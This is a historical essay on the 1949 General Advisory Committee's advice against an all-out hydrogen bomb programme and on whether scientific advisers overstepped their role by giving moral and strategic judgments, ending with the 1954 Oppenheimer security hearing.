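# Should Technical Advisers Give Moral and Strategic Judgments on Building Weapons?

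## What were the advisers of 1949 asked to do?

In October 1949 a committee of scientists and engineers advised the United States government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Some of their reasons concerned physics and production, but others were strategic or plainly moral. Critics replied that a technical committee had no business offering strategic or moral opinions, a complaint summed up in the slogan that experts should be "on tap, not on top". President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The argument over whether the advisers had any right to give those opinions continued after his decision, and it returns whenever specialists who know how to build something dangerous say that nobody should build it. To judge whether the advisers exceeded their instructions, we first need to know what they were asked to do.

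### The weapon and the committee

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, of uranium 235 or plutonium, and releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. A hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. The proposed fuel in 1949 was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is cheap to obtain. According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, part of the official history of the American nuclear programme, deuterium needed about 400 million degrees to fuse, and an atomic bomb did not get that hot. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the panel at the centre of this dispute, described a possible solution. A fission bomb would ignite some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that burns more easily, and the tritium would ignite the deuterium. Nobody knew whether this would work. If it did, designers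 could make the explosion larger and larger by adding deuterium, limited only by the need to carry the bomb to a target. People at the time called the weapon the Super and expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs.

The Super needed tritium, and the practical way to make tritium was to expose lithium to neutrons in a reactor. The same neutrons could have made plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Tritium also decays, with half of it gone in a little over twelve years. So a country that wanted Supers would probably have to give up some fission bombs or build new reactors, and the choice between Supers and fission bombs depended on what each weapon was good for.

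The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians chaired by David Lilienthal, had run the weapons programme since taking it over from the Army in 1947. Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Senator Brien McMahon. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up the AEC, also created a General Advisory Committee of nine members chosen by the President. Section 2(b) of the Act required the committee to advise on "scientific and technical matters" relating to materials, production, and research and development, but did not list strategy, diplomacy or ethics.

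The committee's nine members were among the most eminent figures in American science. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, was chairman. The others were the physicists Enrico Fermi, I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge; the metallurgist Cyril Smith; the chemist Glenn Seaborg; James Conant, also a chemist but by then better known as president of Harvard; Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories; and Hartley Rowe, an engineer and an executive at the United Fruit Company. Many of them also served on other high-level panels. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article that followed the release of the committee's report in 1974, this gave several of them more influence than the sum of their seats would suggest. The Department of Energy history adds that the committee had overturned AEC decisions before. Its legal role was to advise, but the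 AEC found it hard to ignore in practice, and that difference accounts for some of the heated dispute that followed.

### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 (Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). An American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up the debris, and the White House announced the news on 23 September. It should not have been a shock, because most American atomic scientists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and the Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. But officials and members of Congress had forgotten the estimate or had never heard it. Many of them had also counted on the American monopoly to offset the much larger communist armies.

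Most of the proposed responses were to expand existing work, with more ore, more plants and more fission bombs. Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, instead called for a "quantum jump" in a memorandum of 5 October. He wanted an intensive effort on the Super, comparable if necessary to the wartime project that had produced the first atomic bomb. Strauss, the Super's chief advocate on the commission, also urged his colleagues to put the subject to the General Advisory Committee. When Strauss raised the Super with Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, Souers went to Truman and found that the President seemed to know nothing about it.

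Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Berkeley physicists who were not on the committee, flew to Washington and had lunch with McMahon on 10 October. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a record of the lunch from the Joint Committee's files. According to that record, the two men warned that the Soviets might already be ahead and said that for the first time they feared America could lose a war. They were physicists making claims about Soviet priorities and the outcome of a war, and McMahon was delighted to hear them. A week later he wrote to the AEC demanding an effort as bold and urgent as the original atomic project.

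### What the AEC wanted to know

Lilienthal had already called Oppenheimer to arrange a special meeting when Sumner Pike, the commissioner then acting as chairman, sent the formal questions in a letter on 21 October. Pike began broadly, asking whether the AEC should curtail or stop anything it was doing, and what more it ought to do for "the common defense and security". He then asked about civil defence and the expansion of production before turning to the Super. Some of his questions about the Super were ones a committee of physicists would expect, such as how much scientific talent, facilities and money it would require, and how far it would compete with fission weapons for neutrons.

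Some of Pike's questions were not technical. He asked whether it was "clear that the United States would use a 'super'" if it had one, and he wrote, "What would be the military worth of such a weapon, if delivered?" As Galison and Bernstein quote the letter, he also asked whether a Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing weapons.

The advisers made three kinds of judgment. A technical judgment is a claim about what can be built, how well it would work, how soon and at what cost. The committee made one when it gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A strategic judgment is a claim about military worth, an adversary's response or the effect on national security. The committee's majority made one in concluding that atomic bombs would serve about as well as a Super for reprisal. A moral judgment is a claim that building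 or using something is right or wrong. Fermi and Rabi made one when they called it "wrong on fundamental ethical principles" to begin the programme.

In his letter, Pike openly asked for strategic judgments as well as technical ones. On its face, his question about use called for a prediction of what some future president would do, but it is difficult to think about for long without asking whether he ought to. Pike did not ask whether it would be wrong to build the Super. He tied his phrase about what the AEC "ought to do" to defence and security, so reading it as a moral question is a stretch. The advisers answered the strategic question because the AEC had put it to them, but they volunteered most of the moral answer.

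A critic could still object that Congress had set up the committee to advise on scientific and technical matters, and that the AEC had no power to extend that role to military strategy through Pike's letter. The Pentagon thought it alone should judge military worth. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had refused to let even the AEC take part in deciding how many weapons the country needed, arguing that the AEC was the "producer" and the armed services the "consumer". By that reasoning, the commissioners themselves had only a technical role, and their advisers had even less claim to judge military needs.

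Johnson's division of labour depended on the consumer, the military, which had not done its part. Strauss pointed out in early November that the AEC did not know whether the military wanted the Super. In February 1950, after the President had decided, Pike asked whether the services had set a formal requirement for the weapon, and was told they had not yet done so. When the AEC asked its scientists about the weapon's military worth, nobody better placed had answered that question.

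The meeting seems to have been designed to cover more than physics. It opened on Friday 28 October with George Kennan, a State Department official and expert on the Soviet Union, who answered questions about the world situation for almost an hour. The physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber came next. On Saturday the General Advisory Committee heard from the commissioners and then from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who brought several senior officers. They discussed whether the United States would launch an atomic attack on the Soviet Union if Soviet forces moved into Western Europe, and the officers were unsure. Bradley said that the main advantage of the Super would be psychological. The committee listed its State Department and military briefers in the covering letter to its report, so the AEC knew what the advice was based on.

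Two days of briefings cannot make a physicist an expert in strategy. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, doubted that the committee could reach any conclusions over a long weekend, and proposed that a separate panel study the issues for several weeks. Gordon Dean, a commissioner, liked the idea and wanted military and outside experts on the panel. Lilienthal was to suggest it to the committee. Instead, the committee wrote its report that Sunday. The eight members present (Seaborg was in Sweden) all opposed an all-out effort, though Fermi's and Rabi's position depended on the Soviet response to a proposed pledge.

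### From advice to order

The report went to the AEC, which could not agree on it. Oppenheimer asked Lilienthal whether the commission would object if the committee took the question straight to the President, and Lilienthal passed this on to his colleagues. The commissioners called the advisers back for a meeting on 7 November. Dean left with the impression that the meeting was meant to change his mind, which it did not do.

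Two days later, Lilienthal (1949) and his four fellow commissioners sent Truman a covering memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. They explained that the AEC ordinarily decided for itself, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon, but that the destructive power of the Super made this case different. "We recognize fully that this decision is one for the President", they wrote. They also claimed more than a technician's part in it, saying that "our role should be more than that of experts" on cost, feasibility and the efficient use of materials. The committee therefore reported to five people who took a similar view of their own job. This does not prove the view was right, but it makes it hard to describe the advisers as rebels within an otherwise technical agency.

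The commissioners tried to separate technical judgments from other kinds. They set out eleven "technical premises", on which all five agreed, and listed seven "general considerations" separately. But some of the technical premises were not purely technical. One was that the Soviets could probably build a Super in about the same time as the Americans, which is partly an intelligence estimate. Another was that delivery by ship might leave the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, which is a strategic judgment.

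They then disagreed about whether to develop the Super. Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing it "at this time". Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and, if that failed, to develop the weapon, provided the Defense Department agreed. Strauss also thought the memorandum should wait until the State and Defense departments had given their views on diplomacy and military value. Smyth, a physicist, ended his statement by writing, "I am keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field."

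Truman did not immediately accept or reject the majority's advice. On 18 November he handed the question to a special committee of the National Security Council made up of Lilienthal, Johnson and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. McMahon argued for the Super in a 5,000-word letter to the President, and the Joint Chiefs held that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. The General Advisory Committee met again in early December and reported that no member wished to change his view. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the advisers' position, and Lilienthal asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer. Truman's staff replied that the paper was confidential advice to the President, so the advisers never got to answer it.

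On 31 January 1950 the special committee agreed to recommend going ahead, though Lilienthal added a long statement of his misgivings. Its three members met Truman in his office at about 12:35. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman interrupted to say that he thought the United States should never use such weapons, but that Soviet behaviour left no choice but to make them and public excitement had ruled out a quiet review. The members left before 12:45. Truman ordered the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee was holding a regular meeting in Washington that afternoon, and Lilienthal went to tell its members. Some thought of resigning. He asked them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest, and they had to keep quiet in public.

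The committee's opposition helped to cause about three months of argument inside the government, but the committee had no power to do more. A few days before the argument ended, Lilienthal told Acheson that if the AEC had backed the Super in November, nobody would have considered the fundamental issues at all. He had an interest in believing this, but it is plausible.

### "On tap, not on top"

People most often credit the saying to George William Russell, an Irish writer and editor, in about 1910. If that is right, the saying is older than the bomb and began with no connection to weapons, and Winston Churchill, whom others credit, can only have repeated it. Neither attribution is certain, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It matters more that the slogan can mean at least three different things, and that people shift from one to another.

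Under the weak version of the rule, experts should not make the decision. Giving a scientific committee a veto over a weapons programme would break this rule, but nobody did that in 1949. The committee advised the AEC, the AEC advised the President, and the President overruled the majority of both.

The middle version holds that experts should not make recommendations. Under it, an adviser could tell the AEC that the Super had a better than even chance of working within five years, but could not add "We recommend strongly against such action", a sentence six of the members signed. The rule would also have barred the same report's recommendations to promptly start a project to produce neutrons and to do more work on tactical weapons, and most agencies keep a technical committee to get advice of that sort.

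Under the strong version, experts should not voice moral or strategic views at all, even if they make no recommendation. Bethe kept to it that Friday afternoon. Some days earlier he had decided to stay out of the Super project, because he had come to think that after a war with such weapons the world would not be worth preserving, even for the winners. But he spoke to the committee only about whether the bomb was feasible.

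Read literally, the slogan supports only the weak version, because being "on top" means being in charge. Using the slogan against the advisers of 1949 requires the middle or strong version, which needs a separate argument. The strong version is also hard to reconcile with Pike's letter, because an adviser who followed that version would have had to return the letter's question about military worth to the AEC unanswered.

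## Which parts of the 1949 report went beyond physics?

Anyone who holds the advisers to the middle or strong version of the rule has to say which of their sentences broke it. That requires separating the technical, strategic and moral claims, which appear throughout the report. It consists of a covering letter from Oppenheimer to Lilienthal, three numbered parts, and two annexes in which the members gave separate recommendations on the Super.

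### The weapons the committee wanted

Most of Part I is about making more atomic weapons. The General Advisory Committee was "not satisfied" with the scale on which the country was producing fissionable material, and asked the AEC to study how much faster it could build plants and exploit low-grade ores. The committee said the AEC should estimate the cost of expensive projects instead of dismissing them. It also asked for more work on atomic weapons for tactical use against forces in the field, and for a new project to produce neutrons.

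The committee listed six purposes for the neutrons, including making uranium 233, another material that fissions, and tritium for boosters. A booster is a fission bomb with a little deuterium and tritium inside. These light nuclei fuse and release extra neutrons, which split more of the uranium or plutonium. The committee strongly favoured the booster if tests planned for 1951 went well. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* takes this as proof that the members objected to only one use of fusion, not to research on it.

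A physicist can advise on ores and neutrons without leaving his field, but the recommendation on tactical weapons is harder to call technical because it depends on a view about what kind of war the country should prepare for. Conant, for example, hoped the government would rely on ground forces and tactical atomic bombs instead of the Super, according to Galison and Bernstein. A critic who thinks scientists should keep out of strategy ought to object to this recommendation as well, even though it calls for more weapons.

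The Super comes up in Part I in a list of uses for neutrons, the last of which was making tritium for boosters and "super bombs". The members wrote that they all hoped the Super would not prove necessary. A majority thought the AEC should not undertake the Super programme at all, and wanted its contractors to understand that the new reactors were not a step towards it. This first recommendation against the Super appears in a passage about reactors, well before the annexes.

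### The odds, the size and the cost

In Part II, the committee described the weapon. Its members began with their conclusion that none of them would endorse a high-priority programme, and said their reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super" and of the work needed to turn it into a weapon.

To develop the hydrogen bomb, the United States had to make tritium, reduce the very great theoretical uncertainties about how the weapon would behave at extreme temperatures and pressures, and build the designs that looked promising on paper. The AEC then had to test whether the ignition worked. Testing was the main difficulty, because the committee knew of no experiment short of a full explosion that would show whether a design worked. It might take many explosions to produce a working model or to establish that none was possible. Even so, the committee put the odds of success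 at better than even.

Some people later suspected that the advisers, and Oppenheimer in particular, had understated the technical prospects to support a moral objection. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* argues that their technical estimate could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew in 1949. Oppenheimer defended the estimate in April 1954 before the Gray Board, a three-man panel that considered whether he should keep his security clearance. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he said that no committee member had objected to it, though some scientists would have called it too cautious and others thought the weapon was impossible to build.

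The majority annex gives the suspicion a little more support, because six of the same people wrote there that it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". Both statements can be true if the chance is, say, 60 per cent. But someone who read only the annex would think success less likely than someone who read Part II.

The committee next estimated the damage. For 100 to 1,000 times the energy, the majority annex expected only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The two ranges fit a rough rule for large explosions, that the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy. The area therefore grows with the two-thirds power of the energy:

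- 100 times the energy gives 100^(2/3), or about 22 times the area.
- 1,000 times the energy gives 1,000^(2/3), or 100 times the area.

A Super with the energy of a thousand ordinary bombs would devastate about as much ground as a hundred of them spread out. This is partly why cheap fuel did not settle the question of cost. Deuterium cost cents per gram and fissionable material hundreds of dollars, but the Super also needed tritium and wasted much of its energy on ground it had already destroyed. The committee could not say whether the Super would do more or less damage per dollar than a fission bomb. It also noted that its calculation was for a Super that the aircraft likely to be available could carry, and that one carried by ship or submarine would not have that size limit. The memorandum that Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners sent to Truman contains a similar estimate, that by 1956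 a Super programme might not greatly increase the number of square miles the country could destroy in retaliation.

### Two ways of refusing

In Part III, the committee members said they all hoped the world could avoid the development of the Super "by one means or another" and were reluctant to see the United States start it. They agreed that it would be "wrong at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. "Wrong" here could mean immoral or merely unwise, though "at the present moment" fits a policy judgment better than a moral one. The members may have been able to agree on the sentence because it is ambiguous.

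They also wanted the AEC to declassify enough for a public statement explaining the scale of the destruction and making clear that the weapon had no known peaceful use. The statement could name deuterium as the main source of energy but should leave out the role of tritium and the means of ignition. The committee was well qualified to advise on what physicists could safely reveal, but whether the President should make such a statement was a political matter.

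The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Conant wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Buckley, Smith and Rowe also signed. They wanted the country to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviets used a Super. They saw giving up the weapon as a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war".

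Fermi and Rabi wanted the President to declare that starting a programme to develop the Super was wrong on ethical principle, and at the same time to invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They did not ask for inspectors. The pledge they proposed on moral grounds depended on a technical claim from Part II, that nobody could trust a Super without exploding one. If that was right, a country that broke the pledge would have to run a test, and they thought it highly probable that other countries could detect it.

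Both groups would have had the United States forgo the Super if the Soviet Union took the pledge and kept it. If the Soviet Union refused, the six would still have renounced the weapon, while Fermi and Rabi would have left the United States free to build it. Fermi and Rabi's annex does not state this condition, which appears instead in a note to the commissioners' memorandum and in Part III of the report, where the committee wrote that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

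Oddly, Fermi and Rabi, who called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", were the ones prepared to see it built in some circumstances, even though a Soviet refusal to give it up would not make it less evil. Galison and Bernstein also argue that neither annex explains why the United States would need a Super if the Soviets had one, when Fermi and Rabi themselves thought atomic bombs adequate for retaliation. The word "initiate" could reconcile their position. They said it was wrong to initiate a programme, and a country that builds a weapon after its rival has refused to give it up is arguably not initiating one. Fermi may also have been reluctant to rule the weapon out. Lilienthal's diary records him saying the day before that one must explore the Super and build it, which would leave open whether anyone should use it.

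The majority's refusal was also less absolute than it looks. The AEC had asked about an immediate all-out effort, and the six answered that question and then a larger one, writing that a Super "should never be produced". But in the next sentence they wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes", which left room to reconsider. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said under cross-examination in 1954 that the advisers had told the AEC "this could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition". Perhaps they had said so in discussion, but in Part III, which he agreed he had written, the majority asks for "an unqualified commitment".

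Oppenheimer also compared the tone of the two annexes for the Gray Board. He read out the passage by Fermi and Rabi about an evil thing and fundamental ethical principles, then said that the majority's version was "not quite so ethical and fundamental" and read its closing sentence about setting an example. His comparison describes the arguments fairly. The six members in the majority weighed the dangers to mankind against the military advantage and found the dangers greater, while Fermi and Rabi started from the dignity of every human being, including "a resident of an enemy country", and concluded that nothing could justify using the weapon. The comparison is less fair about the language, since the annex he signed used the words "slaughter" and "a weapon of genocide". He was trying to keep his clearance at the time, and it probably suited him to make his own annex sound more like a policy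 judgment.

### Sorting the sentences

The table below sorts eleven statements from the report and its annexes into technical, strategic, moral and political judgments. Political judgments concern public opinion, diplomacy or what the government should announce. Some statements fall into more than one category.

| Where | What the committee wrote | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Part I | More effort "to make atomic weapons available for tactical purposes" | Strategic, with technical advice on design |
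| Part II | "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years" | Technical |
| Part II | "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except delivery | Technical |
| Part II | "uncertain to us whether the super will be cheaper or more expensive" | Technical, given assumptions about aircraft |
| Part II | "not a weapon which can be used exclusively" against military installations | Technical and strategic, with a moral consequence |
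| Part II | Its use extends "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" | Moral |
| Part III | Declassify enough for "a public statement of policy" | Political |
| Majority annex | "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them" | Strategic |
| Majority annex | The psychological effect of owning it would be against American interests | Political |
| Minority annex | A foreign test "could be detected by available physical means" | Technical |
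| Minority annex | "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" | Moral |

The claim that the Super could not be confined to military targets is the hardest of these to place, because it depends on several steps of reasoning even though it looks like a fact about a bomb. The committee said that designers could make smaller Supers if the ignition worked, but saw no chance that these would be an economical alternative to fission bombs. Fermi and Rabi likewise wrote that the weapon was an advantage only at 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an ordinary atomic bomb. They calculated that a Super of that size would destroy between 150 and about 1,000 square miles. If no military target is that large, anyone who uses the weapon will kill enormous numbers of civilians, and if killing them is wrong, so is using the weapon.

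The report's claims about economics and area are technical, and the last step of its argument is moral. The argument also depends on a claim about targets, which physicists are no better placed to judge than anyone else. Strauss rejected the claim about targets. In a memorandum attached to his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), he argued that an army could use the Super tactically, because a mobilised enemy force occupies an area of about the right size. Dean thought it might work against a fleet, an island or a large air base. If they were right, the Super could have military uses, and the moral argument would have to depend on how commanders were likely to use it. The committee had heard from senior officers the day before, but Galison and Bernstein found no sign that the military had settled whether suitable Soviet targets existed. The members seem to have made that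 judgment themselves.

The majority's statement that the Super was "in a totally different category from an atomic bomb" is also difficult to classify. According to Lilienthal's diary, on the Saturday of the meeting Buckley saw no moral difference between some amount of destruction and a multiple of it, and Conant answered that there were grades of morality. Buckley signed Conant's annex the next day, so either he had changed his mind or he was willing to sign a document containing a sentence he doubted. Senator McMahon later made Buckley's objection to Truman, asking what distinguished 1,000 square miles scorched by one Super from the same area destroyed by 143 fission bombs.

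Physics partly supports the majority against McMahon. A fission bomb's yield has a practical limit and the Super's, as they understood it, had none, so the two weapons did differ in kind. But that difference doesn't answer McMahon, because he was comparing equal amounts of damage. To answer him, the six members needed to argue that it matters morally whether one crew or 143 can destroy a region, and they did not.

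### "Attached to the report, but not a part of it"

Oppenheimer wrote in the covering letter that the recommendations on the Super were "attached to the report, but not a part of it", and that they reflected the opinions of members. A defender of the committee could see this separation as proper, because it kept the science in the report and put the opinions in an attachment that the AEC could ignore.

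The report does not fully separate technical claims from moral ones. Part II, the most technical section, contains the sentence about "exterminating civilian populations". That sentence is harsh about existing policy as well as the Super, since the members wrote that the new weapon would carry this policy "much further than the atomic bomb itself". Part III contains the shared statement that an all-out effort would be wrong, and the annexes contain technical claims about damage and detection.

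The body of the report contains mostly what all eight members could sign, including some moral and political statements. They moved the rest to the annexes when they could not agree on what to promise. The passage on neutrons is an exception, because it includes an opinion held only by a majority. The AEC could therefore tell which statements had the whole committee's support and who had signed the others, but the division did not separate physics from ethics. Fermi and Rabi, at least, did not claim that it did. They began their annex by saying that nobody could separate a decision on the Super from "consideration of broad national policy".

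### Accepting the physics and rejecting the advice

Strauss more or less kept the report's technical findings and discarded the rest. His memorandum started from the premise that the weapon appeared feasible, with a better than 50-50 chance. He recommended developing it at the highest priority, subject to the views of the Defense Department on its value as a weapon and of the State Department on diplomacy. He also disputed some technical points on technical grounds. He thought development might take about two years, and he cited new studies indicating that many hundreds of Supers would be needed to pollute the atmosphere dangerously, where the commissioners had earlier feared that perhaps ten would be enough.

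To reach the opposite conclusion, he needed strategic premises of his own, including that the United States should be as completely armed as any possible enemy and that "a government of atheists" would not give up a weapon on moral grounds. Like the advisers' hopes for world opinion, these premises went beyond physics. The Joint Chiefs also separated the moral part of the case from the rest and rejected it, holding that the military considerations "decisively outweigh the possible social, psychological and moral objections", as quoted by Galison and Bernstein. They disputed some of the technical part too, because they expected the Super to use ore and industrial plant more efficiently than fission weapons.

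A reader could separate the report's technical claims from its other judgments, but only sentence by sentence. Accepting all of Part II would have meant also accepting its description of American bombing policy. The commissioners did some of this sorting for Truman by listing their technical premises separately. That list included the odds of success and the need for a full test, but they put the observation that the Super would be a tool of mass destruction under general considerations.

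Oppenheimer's testimony suggests that technical doubts did not decide the matter for the advisers. He told the Gray Board that they had not based their recommendations on lack of feasibility, and that cost was neither the primary ground nor the only one. He said, "We did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made." That is hard to reconcile with the opening of Part II, where the committee said its reasons stemmed largely from the technical nature of the Super and the work it required. The two accounts conflict less if "technical nature" refers mainly to the weapon's unlimited power, but the work required must refer to the difficulty of making it.

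Oppenheimer called the advisers' conclusions "total views", which took in how good the weapon was, what the enemy would probably do, what the country could do with it and how far its development was inevitable anyway. He did not claim that the technical facts were irrelevant. The main inventions that made the hydrogen bomb practical came in 1951. Oppenheimer said it was a matter of speculation whether the committee would have taken the same view in 1949 if it had known what its members learned later.

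## What did critics say the advisers had done wrong, and how were they defended?

Critics of the committee's advice could say that it was mistaken, because the Super was worth having or because refusing it would not restrain the Soviet Union. They could also say that it was improper, because physicists and engineers should not give such advice even if they were right. Only the second objection depends on a rule about what experts may do. In 1949 and 1950 the leading critics mostly argued that the advice was mistaken. Officials pressed the charge of impropriety in 1954, when Oppenheimer had to defend his security clearance.

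### The complaints of 1949 and 1950

Strauss had urged his fellow commissioners to consult the committee about the Super, so he had little basis for objecting when its members gave their advice. He told Truman that they had drawn the wrong conclusion. He deferred to the Defense and State departments on military value and diplomacy, which suggests that he believed to some extent in a division of labour. But he also argued from Soviet atheism, which was neither a technical matter nor one the AEC had special knowledge of.

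Senator McMahon also argued on the merits. When he asked about the 143 fission bombs, he was disputing the committee's moral reasoning, which he would not have needed to do if he had thought physicists should not offer any. Anyone who held the strong version of the rule would also have objected when Lawrence and Alvarez gave him their strategic opinions over lunch, but McMahon was delighted with the physicists who agreed with him.

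In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held that military considerations outweighed the moral objections, which meant they had weighed those objections rather than ruled them out. The Chiefs also made a moral argument, that war is immoral whatever weapons are used and that the guilt lies with the nation that starts it. That may be right, but military training gives no more authority on the point than training in physics does. The Pentagon had a better claim when it insisted that it alone should judge military worth. If that claim was sound, the advisers should have declined to answer Pike's question about how many existing weapons a Super was worth, but they and anyone else could still have discussed whether the weapon was wrong.

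Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the Super during the war and wanted the country to build it, came closer to stating a rule. In "Back to the Laboratories", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1950, he left the decisions about the hydrogen bomb to the American people and their representatives. Nobody on the committee had disputed that the decisions were theirs. But Truman had already decided by March, and with his title Teller was inviting scientists to leave the argument and get back to work. That is closer to saying that scientists shouldn't give their moral and strategic judgments, which doesn't follow from the premise that others decide. A president can keep the decision to himself and still want to know what the people who would build the weapon think of it.

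By 1954 Teller's main complaint was that Oppenheimer had given bad advice. According to the excerpts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954), he told the Gray Board that Oppenheimer's recommendations had more often hindered the work than helped it. Teller saw no reason to deny clearance on grounds of intent, but he said that if the question was one of wisdom and judgment since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant it. He was treating mistaken advice, rather than overstepping an adviser's role, as the reason to exclude Oppenheimer.

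### Robb's question about the *Monitor*

Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) recounts that the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 over his past Communist associations and his conduct on the hydrogen bomb, then voted four to one in June 1954 against restoring it. Between those dates, the Gray Board questioned him and more than thirty other witnesses. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002) reprints about a quarter of the transcript, including the exchange in which the board's counsel, Roger Robb, put the charge of overstepping to Oppenheimer.

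On 5 May, the day before the hearing closed, Robb asked Oppenheimer whether he considered himself an expert in war. "Of course not," he answered. "I pray that there are experts in war." He agreed that he had expressed rather strong views on strategy and tactics, and Robb asked why he had felt this was his function as a scientist. Oppenheimer said that "having played an active part in promoting a revolution in warfare", he needed to be as responsible as he could for what came of it.

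Robb then asked whether building the *Monitor*, an ironclad warship of the American Civil War, had qualified its designer, John Ericsson, to plan naval strategy. Samuel Silverman, one of Oppenheimer's lawyers, objected that this was argument, but Gordon Gray, the chairman, let the question stand. Oppenheimer answered, "Merely because he built the Monitor would not qualify him to plan naval strategy."

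Robb then asked whether Oppenheimer now thought he had gone beyond his proper function in counselling on strategy and tactics. "I am quite prepared to believe that I did," Oppenheimer replied, though he said he needed to know whom he had been counselling and in what terms. He was sure he had sometimes gone too far, but he did not want to give the impression that he had been making war plans. Robb said he had no particular occasion in mind and was only exploring Oppenheimer's philosophy.

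Neither man mentioned the hydrogen bomb report in this exchange, so it is weak evidence that Oppenheimer was confessing to a fault in the advice of October 1949. Robb introduced the subject by referring to strategic and tactical airpower. Oppenheimer answered with the example of Project Vista, a study in which academics had worked alongside many military consultants. He said that daily discussions with soldiers and staff officers gave the project its value. This is a good defence of Vista but a weaker one of the General Advisory Committee, which had no officers among its members and heard from some for part of a Saturday.

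Robb also changed the charge from one question to the next. He first asked why a scientist should "express views" on strategy, which the strong version of the rule forbids. With Ericsson he asked about someone who would "plan" strategy, which is close to deciding it and so falls under the weak version. He ended by asking about someone who would "counsel", which only the middle and strong versions forbid. Oppenheimer could agree that Ericsson was unqualified to plan naval strategy without disavowing anything he had done in 1949, because the committee had not planned strategy.

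Robb's comparison leaves out two things. Nobody in his example asks Ericsson for his opinion, whereas Pike had asked the committee about military worth. With the word "merely," Robb also understates the relevance of Ericsson's knowledge, which would bear on the strategy even if it could not settle it. An admiral who ignored the designer on what the ship could survive would be planning badly, although designing a ship does not make someone an admiral. The committee's claim that the Super was too large for most targets similarly combined physics with a judgment about the targets.

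Silverman tried to repair the damage by asking, presumably in hope of a yes, whether a scientist needed some idea of how the military would use weapons in order to advise it properly. Oppenheimer said, "It depends." He thought his colleagues had built the atomic bomb without any idea of military problems, while the people who developed radar had needed a very good idea of the campaign. He added that in peacetime even the military does not always know what it will face. That remark fits the autumn of 1949, when the services had set no requirement for the Super.

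### Earlier advice that nobody called improper

Earlier in the same cross-examination, Robb produced two letters that Oppenheimer had written in September and October 1944 to Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project. The defence had never seen them. In the September letter, Oppenheimer recommended that thermonuclear reactions "be pursued with vigor and diligence, and promptly". He gave a political reason as well as a scientific one, saying the exploration was important for "the political evaluation of the possibilities of our project".

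Robb wanted the letters to show that Oppenheimer had once favoured the weapon and then changed his mind, and Oppenheimer didn't deny it. "Manifestly by October 29, 1949, I was saying very different things," he said. But the middle version of the rule forbids recommendations for a weapon as well as against one. In 1944 Oppenheimer had made a recommendation about whether to pursue the Super, partly on political grounds, and nobody at the hearing suggested that he had exceeded his role. A critic could reply that he was running a laboratory, and that a letter about research is a smaller matter than a statement that the country should never build the weapon. That is a fair distinction, but it is one of degree, and it doesn't mean that only the later statement was political.

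Advisers who kept to technical questions could still be blamed for a policy. Teller had testified that a board of four people decided at the end of the war that the thermonuclear programme should not be pushed. Oppenheimer thought Teller meant the panel of Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and himself, which had described what was then known about the Super. He said the panel had no authority to decide and was not asked to recommend a decision, and that it did neither. Oppenheimer had reasons to play down his influence, but if his account is accurate, the four men kept to the middle version in 1945 and Teller still took their assessment for a decision.

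### "Departed his role as scientific adviser"

Gray and Thomas Morgan, the majority of the Gray Board, reported on 27 May 1954 that Oppenheimer was loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance. On the hydrogen bomb, they wrote that they did not question his right to his opinions and were willing to assume that he held them out of deep moral conviction. But they were concerned that "he may have departed his role as scientific adviser". They thought he had exercised "highly persuasive influence" in matters where his convictions were "not necessarily a reflection of technical judgment".

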